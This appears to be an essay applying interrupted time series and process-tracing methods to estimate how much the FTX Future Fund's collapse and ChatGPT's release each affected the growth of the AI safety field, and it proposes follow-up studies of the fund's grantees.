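A more accurate name is "interrupted time series", which means a series of measurements of one outcome before and after an event with a known date. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, give the standard model:

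Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂X + β₃TX

Y is the outcome, T is the time since the series began, and X is 0 before the event and 1 afterwards. The earlier trend is β₁, any sudden jump at the event is β₂, and any change in the slope is β₃. The counterfactual is the earlier trend extended past the event. In the worked example, Italy banned smoking in public places in January 2005, and hospital admissions for acute coronary events then ran about 11% below the earlier trend.

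A regression of AI safety's growth needs two variables, one for the loss of the Future Fund and one for ChatGPT. In yearly data, both are 0 through 2022 and 1 from 2023. Because the variables are identical, the regression can estimate only the sum of the two effects. *Impact of a two-dose varicella vaccination strategy and public health measures*, a study of chickenpox in the Chinese city of Shengzhou, could estimate each effect separately because its two interventions, in July 2014 and January 2020, were separated by more than five years of monthly data.

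Monthly figures would barely help separate the effects of shocks 19 days apart. Both shocks also took time to have an effect, because grants run out gradually and people change careers slowly. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Quasi-Experiments*, point out that the longer the delay between an event and its apparent effect, the more alternative explanations there are. They describe a study of alcohol warning labels, which became compulsory in the United States in November 1989. Drinking among pregnant women at a Detroit clinic seemed to respond about seven months later. Some delay made sense because shops first had to sell their old stock, but an analyst who is free to choose the delay can pick the one that gives the largest estimated effect.

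Lopez Bernal and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state the expected delay before they look at the results. Submission deadlines give an independent reason to expect ChatGPT's effect on conference papers mainly in 2024. There is no similarly definite schedule for predicting when the loss of a donor should affect headcounts.

The main danger in a single series is that something else happened at about the same time and caused the change, which Shadish and colleagues call "history". Linden's *Challenges to validity in single-group interrupted time series analysis* gives the example of Florida, which stopped requiring most adult motorcyclists to wear helmets in July 2000. Motorcyclist deaths, which had been falling since 1975, jumped at once and kept rising. Several studies attributed the increase to the repeal. But deaths rose similarly in states that had kept their helmet laws, because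 motorcycle registrations had started rising across the country.

Besides suggesting a false effect, a single series can hide a real one, as in Linden's other example. Cigarette sales in California were already falling before the state raised its tobacco tax, so the tax seemed to have done little. But after the increase, sales fell much less in similar states than in California, which suggests that the tax did work.

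### The growth equation

The sceptic's case is easiest to see as an equation, with every term in percentage points of growth a year:

growth = prior trend + money effect + capability effect + reputation effect + interaction

The money effect is what losing the Future Fund did to growth, so it is probably negative. The reputation effect is what the FTX scandal did to growth apart from the lost grants. The interaction is the difference between the shocks' combined effect on growth and the sum of the effects they would have had separately.

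McAleese's technical headcounts grew by about 26% a year from 2022 to 2025, compared with 17% in his earlier forecast. If the forecast is the prior trend, the money, reputation, capability and interaction effects add up to 9 percentage points, but that total can't determine the size of each one. Even if the reputation and interaction effects were both zero, any money effect would fit as long as the capability effect made up the difference.

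The table shows three such pairs. The last two columns give the number of technical staff there would have been in 2025, starting from 300 in 2022, if only one of the shocks had happened.

| Money effect | Capability effect | Staff in 2025 if FTX had survived | Staff in 2025 if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +9 | 600 | 480 |
| −10 | +19 | 750 | 370 |
| −30 | +39 | 1,140 | 200 |

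All three pairs produce the roughly 600 staff McAleese counted. If the money effect is 0, the Future Fund made no difference to the size of the technical field. If it is −30, the field ended up with more than 500 fewer people than if the fund had survived, and without ChatGPT it would have shrunk by a third.

The fund's budget doesn't rule out an effect as extreme as −30. At its 2022 pace, the fund would have given AI safety about $70 million a year, enough for 700 people at $100,000 each. Most staff cost more than that, some of the money would have gone to governance, and the field would have struggled to find enough mentors. These are good reasons to doubt the largest figure, but they depend on knowing how the field works. The headcounts alone are no basis for preferring one row to another.

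More headcounts wouldn't solve the problem either. Each year's figure would add an equation but also new unknowns, because both effects could grow or fade over time.

The interaction causes a different difficulty, because anyone who asks for "the effect of ChatGPT" has to say whether FTX is solvent. Suppose the prior trend is 17, the money effect −5, the capability effect +20 and the interaction −6, which again gives 26. ChatGPT would then have added 20 points if FTX had survived, but it added only 14 after FTX failed, perhaps because there were fewer positions for newcomers. The loss of the fund would have subtracted 5 points without ChatGPT and 11 with it.

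### A minimum for the other causes

If losing the Future Fund did not help the field grow, the money effect is zero or negative. Then, even without separating the other effects, we know that the capability effect, reputation effect and interaction add up to at least 9, because together they must account for the whole gap and offset any negative money effect.

Shadish and colleagues use the same logic to rule out rival explanations. A second event can explain a change only if it pushes in the same direction. The alcohol labels appeared just before Christmas, when people drink more, so the holidays could not have produced a fall in drinking. Similarly, the loss of FTX as a donor is a poor explanation for faster growth in AI safety.

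This minimum depends on three assumptions:

- **The prior trend was 17% a year.** McAleese's fitted curve actually rose by 28% a year, but it started from too few people. If 28% was the real trend, growth fell 2 points short of it. The minimum becomes −2, so the other causes might have added nothing.
- **The two headcounts cover the same field.** If 60 of the 604 people counted in 2025 appear only because the later list was broader, growth was about 22% a year and the minimum falls to 5.
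- **Losing the fund did not help.** It could have helped if other donors gave more than enough to replace it, or if the closure of weak projects freed experienced people for better ones. Either may have happened on a small scale, but it is hard to believe that they outweighed the damage.

Even if all three hold, the 9 points combine the effect of ChatGPT with those of GPT-4, new government programmes and anything else that changed after 2022, such as a weaker market for programmers. The interaction could also be positive. If ChatGPT alarmed a donor who then supported an organisation left without funding, the loss of the fund did less damage than it would have done without ChatGPT.

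The minimum also doesn't limit how much harm the loss did, so every row of the table satisfies it. If the assumptions hold, we can infer from it that something besides the old trend helped the field grow, but not whether money mattered less than capability progress.

### What the loss of one donor tests

Even if the true money effect were close to zero, that would not show that AI safety doesn't need money. Suppose donors have $100 million and fund the most promising projects first. If they lose $30 million, they drop the least promising projects. The established research groups and training programmes keep their grants, and the field may hardly slow down. If the donors lost the other $70 million as well, those groups would close too. FTX's collapse was closer to the loss of the $30 million, because the largest donor survived and ranked its projects again.

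Losing funding also has different effects from never having had it. The Future Fund existed for nine months, and by the end some of the people it supported had already learned the subject or started an organisation. They are part of the 2022 headcount from which the growth calculation starts. The collapse then led to broken promises and left grantees worrying about clawbacks, which would not have happened if Bankman-Fried had never become a donor. A philanthropist considering an extra $30 million wants to know what new money would add, and the damage from a sudden withdrawal could be larger or smaller than that.

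Dunning's chapter *How relevant is the intervention?* (2012) discusses a similar problem with lotteries. Lottery winnings let a researcher study how money affects political opinions, because chance decides who wins how much. But a windfall may not change opinions the way wages do. FTX's money was also unusual, because it arrived quickly, often in small grants, and came from a man many recipients admired until FTX collapsed.

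The chapter also warns that one event can include several treatments. The launch of ChatGPT combined a capable model with free public access and enormous publicity. If the publicity caused most of the growth in AI safety that followed, an equally capable model kept inside a laboratory would have led to much less growth, and "capability effect" is a misleading name.

It is also unclear what it would mean for capability progress to matter more than money, because product releases and dollars have no common unit. One could compare what share of the 2025 field would be missing without each one, but the shares needn't add up to 100%. If a researcher applied because of ChatGPT and a grant pays her salary, removing either would have prevented the hire, so each gets full credit and the shares total 200%.

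Another definition would compare the effect of a typical year's change in funding with that of a typical year's progress in AI. A donor might instead compare what $1 million achieves when spent on research posts with what it achieves when spent on public demonstrations of AI's dangers. The two causes could rank differently under these definitions, and people who argue about which mattered more rarely say which definition they are using.

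Finally, ChatGPT may have changed what counted as AI safety work. Shadish and colleagues describe how Orlando Wilson took charge of the Chicago police and changed how officers classified crimes, which produced an apparent crime wave. Relabelling after ChatGPT could have inflated the AI safety headcounts in the same way. One of McAleese's readers suggested that American "responsible AI" programmes might also count, depending on the definition. Adding them only to the 2025 list would raise the measured growth rate even if nobody had changed jobs.

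Researchers can check for this. Canada changed its sexual assault law in 1983, and reports to the police then rose steeply. The new law also covered assaults by husbands and by women, so the rise might only have reflected the wider definition. But researchers found that cases with such suspects had increased by just 5%, far too little to explain the rise. The equivalent check for AI safety would apply one definition to the staff lists of both 2022 and 2025. The classification of conference papers did this for published research, but the headcounts have not been checked this way.

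### Testing the steps in between

People often explain single events convincingly without a comparison group, by checking what happened between the supposed cause and its effect. The sceptic's argument so far leaves out this kind of evidence because it treats the field's growth as a single number.

Shadish and colleagues describe how the sociologist H. L. Ross did this for the British Breathalyzer. The police started testing drivers' breath in 1967, with much publicity, and serious accidents on weekend nights fell sharply. Ross checked whether people were simply driving less or drinking less. He found that accidents had fallen even per mile driven, and that sales of beer and spirits had not dropped. More people said they walked home after drinking, and fewer of those killed on the roads had high levels of alcohol in their blood. The best explanation was that fewer heavy drinkers were driving.

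Political scientists call this process tracing. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) distinguishes tests by what passing and failing them mean. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to remain viable, but passing does not confirm it. A "smoking-gun test" checks for evidence that would be very hard to account for if the explanation were false. Passing strongly supports the explanation, while failing weakens it only slightly, because such evidence may be missing even when the explanation is true.

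The difference is clearer with some invented probabilities. Suppose someone starts out thinking that an explanation has a 50% chance of being right.

| | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Belief after passing | Belief after failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop test | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking-gun test | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, provides a hoop test. Safety donors' money can explain the new posts there only if donors paid for them. The British government paid for them, so the explanation fails. The institute matters for the totals because it is listed with 75 staff in McAleese's 2025 tables, more than any other organisation founded that year. Donors could still have contributed by training the people the institute hired, but then a good number of the early staff must have studied or worked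 on donors' grants. Their career histories would show whether they had.

In April 2023, after ChatGPT launched, the government announced the taskforce that preceded the institute. This timing is consistent with the claim that ChatGPT led to the institute, but it doesn't establish it, because ministers could have planned something similar before the launch.

Bengio's change of mind is close to a smoking gun for the claim that progress in AI brought new people to AI safety. He had known the argument since 2019 but acted on it only after trying ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would be hard to explain if the new systems had not affected him. His account is weaker evidence for a reader who thinks he was already changing his mind in 2022. Collier accepts that the same fact can be a smoking gun or a mere hint, depending on what one already believes.

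Similar evidence supports the money view. Kettnaker left his Cambridge doctorate when his grant from the Future Fund fell through, which would be hard to explain if the money had made no difference to him. According to a paper in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014), passing a smoking-gun test supports one explanation without excluding others. Both causes evidently affected somebody, but we can't tell from two men's stories how many others were like them.

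A larger set of stories could help show what drew people into AI safety. A researcher could draw 100 names at random from the people who took their first AI safety job in 2023 and ask when each became interested, when they first applied, who paid them and what they would otherwise have done. Dated applications and payroll records would help correct faulty memories. If 45 of the 100 had already applied for safety jobs before November 2022, ChatGPT can't have sparked the interest of those 45. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

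### Comparing the Future Fund's own applicants

The Future Fund's records could provide a much better estimate of what its money did than the field's total can. All the fund's applicants lived through both the scandal and the launch of ChatGPT, but only some got grants, so comparing those who did with those who didn't would remove most of the confounding in that total.

The closest thing to a natural experiment is a comparison between grants the fund paid shortly before it failed and similar grants it had approved but not yet paid. Suppose two researchers won approval in October 2022. One received her money on 4 November, while the other was still waiting for a form from his university when FTX filed for bankruptcy. The paid and unpaid groups should have been much alike if paperwork mostly decided who got paid in time, but not if staff paid the most urgent or most promising projects first.

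Dunning's chapter *How plausible is as-if random?* (2012) recommends presenting evidence on this point before the results. Here, that would mean checking whether the paid and unpaid grantees had similar experience, subjects and grant sizes.

The study would need the approval and payment dates of every grant, any later repayments, other funding that grantees found, and what they were doing two or three years later. Repayments by paid grantees and Open Philanthropy's emergency grants to unpaid ones matter because they made the two groups more alike. The former staff and the bankruptcy estate presumably hold most of the financial records, but no published study seems to have used them for this purpose.

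The small sample would also make the estimate imprecise. Suppose 60 AI grantees had been paid and 40 had not, and after two years 70% of the first group and 50% of the second still worked on AI safety. The difference is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 39. The study could detect a large effect but would probably miss a moderate one.

In its open call of early 2022, the fund accepted 69 of more than 1,700 applications, so it must have turned down some that were nearly as good. Researchers could also compare the applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, as Jacob and Lefgren did for medical research. The rejected applicants were never promised money, so combining this study with one of the unpaid grantees could give some idea of whether a broken promise does more harm than a rejection.

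This design needs the reviewers' scores and a follow-up of applicants on both sides of the cut-off. If reviewers did not score applications, or staff often overruled the scores, there may be no clear cut-off. Only 15 of the successful applications were about AI, so a useful study would have to include the fund's other causes and assume that grants worked much the same way there. When the fund described its grants in June 2022, a reader suggested following up with both funded and rejected applicants after a few years to estimate what the money had achieved. The fund closed five months later, and nobody seems to have done this.

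The fund also ran something close to a true experiment. Besides the people with their own grant budgets, it gave more than 60 others a quick way to recommend grants. To try several versions of the programme, it partly randomised who took part in which. An outside researcher could compare how many projects each group started and how many lasted. By Titiunik's strictest definition, the randomised part would count as a natural experiment for that researcher, because someone else did the randomising.

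Comparing the two groups would test ways of giving money away more than the effect of the money itself, since both groups could get projects funded. The researcher would need the original assignments, including those of people who declined, and every grant each person recommended. The fund kept its list of recommenders private and did not say how many it had assigned at random. It planned to review the trial in October 2022, a month before it collapsed, and no evaluation appears to be public.

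None of these studies could measure ChatGPT's effect, because everyone in them could use it. They could, though, provide an estimate for one of the unknowns in the growth equation. Suppose 200 people lost grants and 20% of them left AI safety as a result. Without those departures, the technical field would have had about 644 people in 2025 instead of 604, and growth would have been 29% a year. The money effect would then be about −3 percentage points, and the other causes together would have added 12. But this counts only people who already had a grant or the promise of one, not those the fund would have supported from 2023 onwards, so the full loss was probably larger.
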